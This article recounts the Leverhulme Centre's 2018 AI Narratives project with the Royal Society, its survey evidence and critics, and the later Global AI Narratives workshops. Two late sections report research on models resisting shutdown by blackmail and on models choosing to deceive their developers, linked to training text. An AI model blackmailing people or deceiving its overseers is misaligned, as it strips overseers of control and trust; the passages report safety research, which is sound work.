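# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2018: AI Narratives, the Royal Society report and policy work

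## What was the Leverhulme Centre, and why did it study stories about AI?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2016 with money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Its staff come from philosophy, literary studies, history, the social sciences and computer science. In 2018 the Centre finished a joint project with the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, on how people in the English-speaking West portray and perceive AI. It also began a successor project, Global AI Narratives, on other parts of the world. That year it also contributed to the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and advised the British Parliament.

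### Founding, partners and staff

Cambridge announced the Centre on 3 December 2015. As Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), the Leverhulme Trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking" and gave Cambridge's proposal £10 million over ten years. Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, became director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who works on machine learning, became deputy director. The partner universities were Oxford, led by Nick Bostrom, Imperial College London, led by Murray Shanahan, and the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. The plan allowed for about ten postdoctoral posts across the four sites. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the grant's length one of its main attractions because it let good researchers expect a lasting career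 in the field.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that Price had founded in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CSER studies threats that could end or cripple civilisation, including pandemics, climate change and advanced AI. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), its staff developed the proposal with Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, but the new centre would be a separate institution that collaborated with CSER. CSER's work on AI concentrated on catastrophe and on machines far more intelligent than people, while the Leverhulme Centre would also study nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

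In practice, CSER and the Centre shared people. Price was CSER's academic director in July 2017 and also held that post at the Centre. Rees sat on the Centre's international advisory board, and Adrian Currie of CSER spoke at two of the workshops on AI stories.

In July 2016 the university announced that Stephen Cave would join the Centre as executive director and manage it day to day. Cave has a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave* profile, spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat before returning to writing and academic life. At the launch on 19 October 2016, the University of Cambridge (2016) presented the Centre as the first of its kind to examine both the risks and the benefits of AI, in the short and long term. The university placed it in its School of Arts and Humanities.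 Early topics included the regulation of autonomous weapons, the transparency of algorithms and the effect of AI on democracy. The Centre started with seven projects. Price later counted ten in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, including technical projects, such as how to align AI with human values, and one on "the narratives we bring to our thinking about AI".

The Centre still exists in 2026. It and CSER are now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre for "human-inspired" AI. The institute's *People* page lists Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, as the Centre's executive director and Cave as its academic director. The university's description of the partnership no longer includes Oxford, only Imperial and Berkeley; Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in April 2024. The original ten years of funding,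 counted from the launch, ended in October 2026, and the university is inviting donors and companies to support the Centre's work.

### What counts as an AI narrative

The project's final report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (the narratives report), defines a narrative, in a phrase borrowed from the literary theorist Mieke Bal, as any collection of texts, images, events or objects that "tell a story". An AI narrative is a story about a machine to which somebody ascribes intelligence. Robots, androids and automata qualify, as do hybrids such as cyborgs. "Intelligence" has more than seventy published definitions, and the team used a short one from Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who sat on the Centre's advisory panel: "the sorts of things that minds can do".

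This definition covers any machine that a story presents as intelligent, even if the machine is not intelligent or could not exist, so the golden servants of the god Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad* count. It also covers nonfiction, so a newspaper article about a medical algorithm, a company's advertisement and a scientist's public lecture can all be AI narratives, as a *Terminator* film is. The team argued that fictional and factual accounts together form one "narrative ecosystem", which influences how researchers develop AI, how the public receives it and how governments regulate it.

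Some press coverage of the Centre itself referred to films about robots. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* carried a still from *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a female robot. When the Centre opened, the AFP news agency report *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub* (Guihaire, 2016) listed smartphones, robot surgeons and "'Terminator' style military droids" among the Centre's subjects. The Centre, a philosophy-led research institute, did plan to study autonomous weapons, but AFP added the comparison with a film robot.

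Scientists tell such stories too. The physicist Stephen Hawking opened the Centre with a speech, which The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) printed in full. Hawking hoped that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, warned that it could "develop a will of its own", and called its rise "either the best, or the worst, thing ever to happen to humanity". The speech was very dramatic, and it counts as an AI narrative by the team's definition. The Centre was therefore studying a kind of story that its own founders and supporters told.

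This definition is wide enough to include every portrayal of a thinking machine. Saying that AI narratives influence public opinion is therefore close to saying that people's opinions depend on what they have read and heard, which few would dispute. The interesting claims are the narrower ones that particular stories dominate, that they mislead, and that they change what researchers, voters or ministers do.

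### Why a scientific academy and literary scholars took it up

The Royal Society came to the subject through its work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2016 and 2017 the Society and the polling company Ipsos MORI ran the first British public dialogue on the technology. AI researchers and demographically representative groups of the public discussed its uses in health and social care, marketing and policing. The Society concluded from this and later dialogues that few people knew much about the technology, though more had heard of its applications. People judged it case by case, and they wanted to know why somebody was developing a given system, who would benefit and whether it was necessary.

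Those results left open the question of where people's hopes and fears about AI come from, if most know little about how it works. The Society answered that they come partly from products people have used and partly from the stories in circulation. In a second project of 2017, the Society worked with the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences, on the governance of data, which raised related questions. The collaboration with the Centre grew out of these two projects.

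The dialogue only partly supports this reasoning. When members of the public had a scientist in the room and a specific use of the technology to consider, they asked practical questions about that use. This suggests that stories about robots matter most when people have no better information, as is usual in public debate.

The Society had another reason, drawn from the history of earlier technologies. Susannah Odell, a policy adviser at the Royal Society, illustrated it in December 2017 with Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who said in 1954 that nuclear power would produce energy "too cheap to meter". It did not, and critics of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since. Odell argued that an early description of a technology can set the standard by which people later judge it, and can be hard to displace. She recommended presenting several competing accounts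 instead of one, and using communicators with no personal stake in the technology. The Strauss example illustrates how long an official's promise can be remembered, but it is not evidence about the effects of novels or films.

The Royal Society also had an interest in how people saw AI, since promoting science is part of its purpose. On its project page, *AI narratives*, it described well-founded public dialogue as key to "continued public confidence" in systems that use AI, and to gaining the benefits of the technology. The project set out to examine both stories that flatter AI and stories that frighten people, though a body with that aim might be less troubled by the flattering ones.

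The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence argued that people imagined intelligent machines long before anybody could build one, so real machines "arrive pre-loaded with meaning" and attract attention out of proportion to what they can do. Historians and literary critics routinely study what such meanings are and how old they are, while computer scientists have no special training in this. The researchers drew on science fiction studies, the history of science and the study of science communication. The project later became part of a wider programme at the Centre on narratives and justice.

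The team suspected from the start that the common stories had little to do with the state of the science, that too many of them were stories of fear, and that too narrow a range of people wrote them and appeared in them. The report's conclusions include all three points. The workshops were therefore better placed to fill out the organisers' existing view than to overturn it, though this doesn't prove that view wrong.

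### The team and the four workshops

Seven people ran the project. Four were at Cambridge: Cave; Kanta Dihal, the postdoctoral researcher who coordinated it; Sarah Dillon, a scholar of literature and science; and Beth Singler, a research fellow in artificial intelligence at Homerton College. Three were at the Royal Society: Claire Craig, its chief science policy officer, and the policy advisers Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor. Dillon led the programme on a year's secondment from the Faculty of English, according to Cambridge's entry in REF 2021's *Impact case study database*, which records the effects that British universities attribute to their research.

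The project was cheap. The Leverhulme grant paid for Cave, Dihal and Dillon, and a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant to an institute for science and religion paid for Singler. The Royal Society awarded Dillon £2,013.10 for the year from September 2017. Four outside readers reviewed the final text, two of whom had links to the work. Ghahramani, by then chief scientist at Uber, had been the Centre's founding deputy director, and the sociologist Amanda Rees had spoken at the last workshop.

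More than 150 experts attended the four workshops in Cambridge and London. The narratives report is dated November 2018, but its annex dates three of the workshops to 2017, so most of the work took place that year.

At the opening meeting, on 16 May 2017, participants asked which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they came from. Most of the twelve speakers were from the humanities, including Elly Truitt, a historian who has written a book on medieval robots, and Will Slocombe, a literary scholar at Liverpool. The participants also heard a computational analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, the closest thing to a quantitative study at the meeting.

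Two weeks later, on 30 May, the organisers brought together people who had lived through public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, and asked what those arguments could teach anyone who had to talk about AI. The eight speakers included the plant scientist David Baulcombe, the physicist Steven Cowley and the climate scientist Tamsin Edwards. None of the project's own team presented. The evidence consisted of recollections by people who had taken part, many of them scientists who had worked in the disputed fields.

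More AI researchers came to the third workshop, "AI myth and reality", which was part of the Centre's annual conference on 13 and 14 July 2017. The speakers included Russell, Shanahan, the roboticists Sabine Hauert and Alan Winfield, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, Cassian Harrison of a BBC channel, and Ben Russell of the Science Museum. Participants discussed the gap between what AI could do and what people believed it could do, and the role of the arts and the media in it. They also discussed how far science fiction influences the people who build AI. Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard of Cambridge, who also spoke, was working with Dillon on a study of what AI researchers read.

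The last workshop, "How do we talk about AI?", took place on 3 May 2018, nearly ten months after the previous one, and was the only one held that year. It aimed to present the earlier findings to people who describe AI to the public for a living, and to work out what they might do differently. The twenty speakers included journalists from *The Economist* and the online magazine *Aeon*, two people from the BBC, the graphic artist Sydney Padua, and Gila Sacks from the government department then responsible for digital policy.

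Only three speakers across all four meetings gave an American university as their affiliation, and almost everyone else worked in Britain. The team acknowledged this limit, describing its subject as the English-speaking West "with a particular focus on the UK".

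## What did the 2018 report with the Royal Society argue, and how strong is its evidence?

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* argued that a few misleading kinds of story dominate how people imagine AI, and that these stories could distort public debate, regulation and research funding. The workshops produced a good deal of material on the stories' content but much less on their effects.

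### Bodies, extremes and missing people

The most visible pattern is embodiment, which means picturing AI with a body, usually a human one. The Royal Society report gives three reasons for it. Most people in the West regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form, as they did with gods, angels and demons. Storytellers also tend to give machines human jobs. C-3PO in *Star Wars*, for example, works as a translator and diplomat and looks like a metal person. Finally, film and television need actors. Viewers sympathise easily with the robots in *Westworld* because humans play them, in familiar plots about escape and self-discovery.

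Film-makers usually give these bodies a sex and often exaggerate it. The T-800, the killer robot of the *Terminator* films, is heavily muscled and aggressive, while Ava in *Ex Machina* is a conventionally beautiful woman. The team acknowledged exceptions. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people depend on a system that surrounds them and worship it until it fails. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds govern society without being tied to a human form.

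Popular accounts also tend towards utopia or catastrophe. In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek suggested that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. The team organised such claims using a scheme by Cave and Dihal, which pairs each of four hopes with a fear. In each pair, the conditions that would fulfil the hope also make the fear possible. AI might defeat ageing and disease, but people who extend their lives with machinery might lose their humanity. It might free people from work and so make them obsolete. It might satisfy every desire, including the desire for company, and leave people with no use for one another. It might supply powerful new weapons, which could turn on their owners. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) calls these pairs immortality and inhumanity, ease and obsolescence, gratification and alienation,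 and dominance and uprising.

The team's third complaint was "narrative injustice", its term for three related problems: some groups seldom write the influential stories, they seldom appear as protagonists, and the stories repeat stereotypes about them. In *Ex Machina*, for instance, the maker of a female robot picks a man with no relevant expertise to judge whether she has human-like intelligence, because the man will find her attractive. Stock images of robots tend to show a white plastic man with European features, which the team connected to a long history of racist ideas about whiteness and intellect. An advertisement for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa showed a mother setting up the device to instruct the father before leaving him alone with their child.

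The team also cited stories that break these patterns. One is the 1997 film *Conceiving Ada*, with Tilda Swinton, which features a female AI researcher and an AI that takes the form of a dog and a bird. The team complained that few people encounter such work.

### The harms, and why the stories stay narrow

The team described several ways these stories could do damage. Inflated promises can feed a hype bubble, and public confidence may fall when the technology disappoints. False fears can distract from less dramatic problems, such as fragile digital infrastructure, biased automated decisions and the loss of privacy. Discussion of employment suffers if people think only of robots replacing workers one for one. Fear can also stop people from adopting useful technology.

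The report argues that policymakers may respond to a misleading story about AI because they or their voters believe it. They may expect too much of AI and leave an industry alone when it needs support or restraint, or fear it too much and stifle it or spend years on needless regulation. Research money may also go to the fields these stories favor, at the expense of less fashionable ones. The report mostly presents these harms as possibilities. It offers nuclear power as an example of hype followed by disappointment, but gives no example of a law or research budget distorted by a misleading story about AI.

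The report is more concrete about why the stories are so alike. Women and people of colour often have less access to training, money and influential platforms, which limits what they can make and how many people see it. Films are expensive, so studios prefer to repeat what has already sold. The *Terminator* series, for example, began in 1984, and its sixth film was due in 2019. Newspapers short of time and money use familiar pictures, and many British outlets illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator. Drama also favours conflict, so writers find dystopias easier to make engaging than perfect worlds where nothing goes wrong. The team saw some room for change, since one unconventional success can give studios a new model to copy, and streaming services such as Netflix had made it easier for cheaper productions to find an audience.

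### Nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

The team cited three earlier public debates as evidence that stories about a technology have consequences. Images of mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki shaped the early public understanding of nuclear technology. Some people hoped its power would provide a new source of energy, and hype led them to expect rapid progress. When progress was slower, their disappointment affected public and private investment. Others feared radiation and a ruined world, and their fears influenced regulation.

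Some workshop participants thought this fear had partly helped, because it encouraged nuclear researchers and engineers to build safety into their working culture. The report therefore concedes that stories of extreme fear can be beneficial if they make people consider safety early. This complicates the rest of its argument, because a frightening story can lead to either careful engineering or a wasted debate. Whether the story does harm depends largely on whether the danger is real, and the team offered no method for telling in advance.

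Supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops promised rice enriched with vitamin A and plants that could survive drought. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would profit, and the debate grew to include multinational companies and the legacy of colonialism. The team concluded that wider concerns can distract from a technology's actual risks and benefits. This is doubtful, because who controls a technology and who profits from it are among its risks and benefits. The team itself observed that people also worried about a few powerful companies or countries controlling AI.

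Climate scientists struggled with language because terms such as "uncertainty" and "low confidence" mean different things to different audiences. Talk of effects decades away can also leave people feeling powerless or uninterested. The team recommended clear models that show the uncertainties and what different policies would do.

These accounts came from people with direct experience of the disputes, and they offer plausible lessons for anyone who has to explain a new technology. They are weaker as evidence about the influence of stories. Nuclear power had real accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so it is hard to separate the effect of frightening stories from the effect of those accidents. Like the example of Strauss's promise, the case studies provide no evidence about novels and films.

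### Advice to people who talk about AI

The team advised journalists, scientists, artists, officials and others who describe AI in their work to state how confident they are about different parts of a story, and to find ways of exciting an audience without adding to hype. It considered any attempt to control public narratives undesirable and impossible.

The team suggested replacing the humanoid robot with colonies of bees and ants, or with businesses and social networks that have a kind of collective intelligence. It also suggested stories about everyday uses of AI. Organisations such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI could help bring more people into the discussion. Research funders could pay for public engagement as part of large grants, and scientists could train for it. The team also wanted more public dialogues, in which people can question researchers and develop their own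 accounts of what they want from AI.

The launch announcement, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), stated the purpose more bluntly, saying that popular culture must become more diverse to "secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". The case for a wider range of storytellers doesn't depend on that aim, and more diverse stories might give people better reasons to distrust an AI system. DeepMind, an AI company, had supported the Society's public lectures on AI and a set of citizens' juries that the report cites as a good example. That support doesn't discredit the advice, but the GM dispute suggests that the public would want to know about it.

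### How strong is the evidence?

The report summarises discussions at four workshops and does not claim to be a systematic review of research. Its account of common stories rests on the judgement of expert scholars, supported by many examples. This is reasonable evidence that the patterns exist, but it cannot establish how common they are. Readers also have to trust that the examples, most of which are famous films, are representative.

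The report's main quantitative evidence is an analysis of film subtitles that Gabriel Recchia presented at the first workshop. It found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. The report gives no figures for this result and refers readers to a forthcoming chapter for details. The team noted that members of the public had also raised control in the Society's dialogue on machine learning. Films may have taught them to worry about it, or screenwriters and the public may worry about it for the same reasons. The subtitles cannot show which explanation is right.

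The team left much to future research. It called for a large survey of whether science fiction influences AI researchers, and for studies of media coverage, since the existing work it cited covered only *The New York Times*. It also proposed case studies that "would evidence the disconnect between media narratives and the actual science", though such studies might equally have found a smaller disconnect than the team expected. The peer review was not very independent of the project, since Ghahramani had helped to lead the Centre at its founding.

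### The "Scary Robots" survey

Cave and Dihal soon collected better evidence about the public. With Kate Coughlan of the BBC, they surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the British population. The 85% who had heard of AI described it in their own words. They then read a short definition and rated their feelings about eight statements, one for each hope and fear, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). They used a similar scale to rate how likely each statement was to come true. Cave and colleagues counted scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely, and scores of 1 to 3 as concerned.

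| Hope or fear | What AI might do, in brief | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
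| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Become better company than people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Provide smarter weapons for the military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Even the "perfect friend" and stronger armed forces, which Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes, caused more concern than excitement. This somewhat supports the idea that people see the fear that comes with each hope. Of the 622 descriptions of AI, 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing something like thinking, while 25% mentioned robots. Another 7.7% expressed unprompted anxiety, some in a single word such as "creepy".

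The survey shows that many British adults were uneasy about AI. Responses to the eight statements are harder to compare, because some statements describe a small change and others an extreme one. It is easier to believe that computers will do more tasks than that anyone will live forever. The statement about obsolescence also mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising, which belonged in the one about alienation. The statement for "uprising" mentioned only computers becoming more powerful than people, so someone could agree with it without expecting a robot rebellion.

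The survey provides very little evidence that stories caused the unease. The researchers asked whether people had met each idea "in the media or in conversation", but did not measure what they watched or read. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, and just two named *The Terminator*. This doesn't rule out an influence, because people can absorb an idea from a film and forget where they got it. Among people with lower incomes and less education, 39% had heard the uprising idea, compared with 47% of others. This surprised the researchers, because tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator, and it fits poorly with the report's emphasis on newspaper pictures.

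The answers suggest another source of anxiety. About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Asked why, many said that companies, scientists or governments would go ahead without listening to people like them. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Someone could hold that view without having seen a film about robots, and more varied films would do little to change it. The team's proposal for public dialogue addresses this complaint more directly, but only if someone acts on what the public says.

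### Critics and later researchers

Later interviews with academics supported the report's description of the problem. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and education. All of them found the division between wonderful and terrible AI unhelpful. They saw a lack of stories about ordinary life with AI, such as cleaning, gardening and care for the elderly, and about subjects such as the environment and social justice. One participant called the situation a "story crisis", though the researchers doubted that "crisis" was the best word.

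Chubb and colleagues put more weight than the 2018 team on who gains from the dominant stories, particularly large technology companies that sell AI as an answer to social problems. They acknowledged that their evidence is limited because they studied what experts believe about AI stories and did not examine the stories themselves. The interviews therefore show that the 2018 team's diagnosis had wide appeal among scholars of the subject, but they do not independently measure what the public hears.

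Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction, objected to a different part of the approach. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), Hermann argued that science fiction does not try to forecast or assess technology, and that writers make machines human-like or autonomous because a drama for a human audience requires it. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), Hermann had read *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception. On that reading, it makes little sense to fault the film for showing a robot that no laboratory can build. The charge of sexism is also harder to judge, because a film can portray a man's control over women in order to condemn it.

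The 2018 team anticipated part of Hermann's objection. It explained that drama needs bodies and conflict, and it discussed *Ex Machina* for what it shows about gender. But it also treated the distance between fiction and current technology as a problem in itself, and on this point Hermann is persuasive. Fiction misleads people about AI only if they take it literally, and neither the workshops nor the survey established how many do. The objection is weaker for company advertisements and scientists' predictions, which the team also counted as AI narratives, because these make claims about the real world.

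### "Decades or centuries"

The complaint that stories are out of touch also depends on a forecast. The team wrote that human-like AI "may take decades or centuries", if it is possible at all, and that many common stories concern matters at least decades away. The team gave no source for these estimates. Expert opinion already varied widely, as Cave and colleagues acknowledged in their survey paper.

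The longer estimates now look too long. A machine that resists being switched off is one of the oldest plots in films about AI, and by 2025 the AI company Anthropic was testing its models for this behaviour in scenarios where a model could act on its own. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials of one such test. The scenarios were invented, and Anthropic did not consider its models capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic, but the results still make it difficult to dismiss stories about disobedient machines as a distraction from real AI. The team's warning about neglecting bias and privacy remains sound, but those problems now exist alongside some that it considered remote.

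### Stories as training data

The 2018 team thought of stories as influencing people, who then build, buy or regulate AI. Developers now train language models on text that includes stories about AI, so a story might also influence a machine directly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch, each with different text about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The ordinary version chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%, adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. The benefit of good examples extended to questions on which the researchers had written no matching documents,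 but the damage from bad examples did not. After further training of the kind that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, the version with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI affects how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that hostile stories do lasting harm. The added documents also mixed science fiction with news and research papers, so the results do not isolate the effect of fiction.

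Anthropic suspects that fiction played a part in the blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude's safety training had not covered situations in which it acted independently, so the model fell back on expectations from its original training text, most likely from science fiction. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, and a larger mixture of such stories and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can help to correct a model, although nobody traced the original behaviour to particular books or films. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of dangerous AI, doubts that its own writing does harm. It argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that one more story has almost no effect among everything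 a model learns from, and that developers could filter out harmful text if necessary. Stories about people may matter as well as stories about robots. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters and found that the assistants picked up traits from the characters they most resembled, including dislikes that the stories conveyed only through body language.

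## How did the project extend beyond the English-speaking West?

Most of the stories in the 2018 report were British or American, and the team expected people elsewhere to imagine AI differently. The successor project, Global AI Narratives (GAIN), organised workshops in Asia, the Middle East and Africa and ended with a book of essays on more than a dozen countries and regions.

### The Terminator and Doraemon

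The Royal Society report put cross-cultural comparison first among its proposals for further research. The team wanted to know whether people everywhere told the same few kinds of story about AI, and whether the same pressures kept those stories narrow. If not, British writers and communicators might learn from other countries.

The team used Japan as its example. It wrote that the most common image of an intelligent machine in Britain is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. It also mentioned two older manga, or Japanese comics. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, is a friendly robot whose series ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a machine that a person steers by remote control. Japanese storytellers, like Western ones, usually give AI a body, but the team thought they more often portray the machine as people's friend or tool and less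 often as their slave or servant.

This contrast appeared near the top of the press release, but the evidence for it is thin. The team cited no count of British or Japanese stories. The team compared a killer from an action film with a character from children's comics, but English-language films also have friendly robots, such as C-3PO. Tetsujin-28 has no autonomy, so it barely fits the project's definition of an AI narrative.

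Mighty Atom's story is also darker than the comparison implies. Hironori Kasahara, a computer scientist at Waseda University in Tokyo, retold it at one of the project's workshops to show that robots in Japan are friends. Dr Tenma builds Atom to replace a son who died in a car accident, then sells the robot to a circus because it doesn't grow. Atom goes on to help people, sometimes fights evil robots and, in an early version, dies for humanity. But the story also contains dangerous machines and an inventor who abandons his creation, as Victor Frankenstein does. Atom shows that a friendly robot can become a national hero, but one example can't establish what most Japanese stories are like or what Japanese people think of AI.

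### From the UN summit to Singapore and Tokyo

The team presented its plans on 17 May 2018 at AI for Good, a United Nations summit. According to Digital Watch's *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018), Dihal traced stories of robot rebellion to a contradictory desire for machines that surpass people in ability but remain beneath them in status. Liu Zhe, a professor at Peking University, told the same session that basing a discussion of trust in AI on science fiction was dangerous. Liu was more worried about people trusting machines too much, because the public in China and other Asian cultures seemed enthusiastic about new technology.

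In *Global AI Narratives*, their slides for the summit, Craig, Dihal and colleagues appealed for academic partners around the world. They planned workshops in Japan and Singapore that autumn, in Africa and South America in the winter, and in South Asia and China the following spring. They promised a report after each workshop, a further report to the 2019 summit and a book in 2021. Waseda University had already joined through Toshie Takahashi, a professor who studies media.

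The first workshop took place at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore on the afternoon of 7 September 2018. According to the programme in the university's *AI Narratives in Singapore* (2018), speakers from the national AI programme, a medical school and the National Library Board first discussed the state of the technology. Scholars and the novelist Kevin Martens Wong then discussed culture and myth. *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019) records that the Leverhulme Centre and CSER also ran a three-day workshop on AI and risk in Singapore that week with the Centre for Strategic Futures. It brought together Singaporean officials, academics and people from industry.

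Cave, Dihal and Dillon then spoke at Keio University in Tokyo on 11 September. The university's *Hopes and Fears for AI* describes how Jun Murai, a professor there, traced Japanese ideas about robots from karakuri (traditional mechanical dolls) to Mighty Atom and Tetsujin-28. The next day, the project held its own Tokyo workshop at Waseda for about forty invited guests, including government officials, a Honda engineer, journalists and Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER.

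The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives* lists a programme with separate sessions on Britain, Japan and Korea. The speakers were mainly academics and researchers, and none were novelists or manga artists. The day ended with an exercise called "Cultural Differences between East and West about AI Images". That title presented as fact a difference that the project was supposed to investigate, and it grouped Japan and Korea together.

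*Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) later drew on the Centre's account of the Japanese findings. It describes Japanese stories as much less concerned with robots rebelling or taking jobs, and links this to a philosophical tradition that stresses the connections between people, animals and machines. This explanation is possible, but a workshop can't separate the influence of philosophy from that of the comics market or of a robotics industry with products to promote. Kasahara's speech moved directly from Atom to Waseda's own robots, including one that played a keyboard with an orchestra in 1985 and another for elderly care.

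### An AI company as a funder

The main grants began after these workshops. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* lists an award of $229,960 from 1 December 2018. DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit of Google's AI company, gave £175,000 from the same month. REF 2021 records the Templeton award as £174,954, almost the same amount. The Leverhulme Trust also supported the work, and a Cambridge fund for African research gave £5,000 towards a workshop.

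DeepMind therefore helped to pay for research into how people see its industry. The 2018 report had called for studies of how money affects the spread of AI stories and of who benefits from them. DeepMind had already shown interest in the team's work in September 2018, when it organised a roundtable on public debate about AI ethics around an essay that Cave and Dihal had published in *Nature*, and opened its briefing paper with a quotation from the essay.

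Dihal and colleagues disclosed both funders in their 2021 report. They wrote that the report's opinions did not necessarily reflect Templeton's views, but made no similar statement about DeepMind. The funding doesn't seem to have kept out harsh criticism of the industry, since the project's final book includes a chapter by Abeba Birhane called "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa". A funder can still influence research without censoring it, for example by supporting a study of perceptions instead of one on corporate power.

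### Ten workshops and a book

The plan had grown by the time the Templeton grant was announced. The University of Cambridge described ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside Britain and North America, where researchers would meet local writers and artists. Each group would share its findings with the others. In 2021 Dihal and colleagues put the number at eleven. The total may depend on how one counts, because the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advertised the sub-Saharan African part as three online workshops.

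The work took longer than the team had hoped. The Cairo workshop took place in October 2019, but the American University in Cairo and the Centre launched its report at the AI for Good summit in 2021. The team had first planned to reach sub-Saharan Africa in winter 2018, and eventually held that part online. The pandemic probably explains some of the delay. The Centre produced reports on at least the Tokyo and Cairo workshops, although it had promised one for every workshop.

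Oxford University Press published the book, Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI*, in 2023, two years later than planned. It has 25 chapters, including six on Europe and seven on East Asia, but only four on Africa, the Middle East and South Asia combined. Several chapters grew out of contacts the project had made. Graham Matthews, who helped run the Singapore workshop, co-wrote the chapter on Singapore, and So-Young Kim, a speaker in Tokyo, wrote about South Korean policy. Rachel Adams, now the Centre's executive director, worked at the South African research council that co-hosted the African workshops, and also contributed a chapter. The project built the international network it had promised, but any effect on how people think about AI is harder to confirm.

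The book also gives reasons to doubt simple national contrasts. In his chapter on Soviet science fiction, Anton Pervushin identifies the "evil robot" and the "funny robot" as the genre's two main ideas of AI, so one country could produce both threatening robots like the Terminator and friendly ones like Doraemon. The book has one chapter on Japan, in which Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White discuss robots with "heart" and the politics of cultural difference.

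### Borrowed robots in the Middle East, and data in Africa

The Cairo report drew on a day of discussion among invited experts and a review of published work. It found a long local history of imagining intelligent machines. The *Thousand and One Nights* includes a brass horseman that directs travellers to a lost city, and engineers in medieval Baghdad described how to build nearly a hundred automata. Imported stories now dominate, and viewers in the region know *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and Japanese cartoons such as *Grendizer*. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End"), set in 2120, borrows from *Blade Runner* and *Star Wars*, but in its story the United States collapses into turmoil and Arab states then win a war to liberate Jerusalem.

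These borrowings make it harder to say that each culture has its own picture of AI. An Egyptian adult may have grown up with stories about American killer robots and heroic Japanese ones, and local writers adapt both. The Cairo team also found that people in the region often imagine robots as female domestic servants, which reinforces the kind of stereotype that the 2018 report had criticised in Britain and America.

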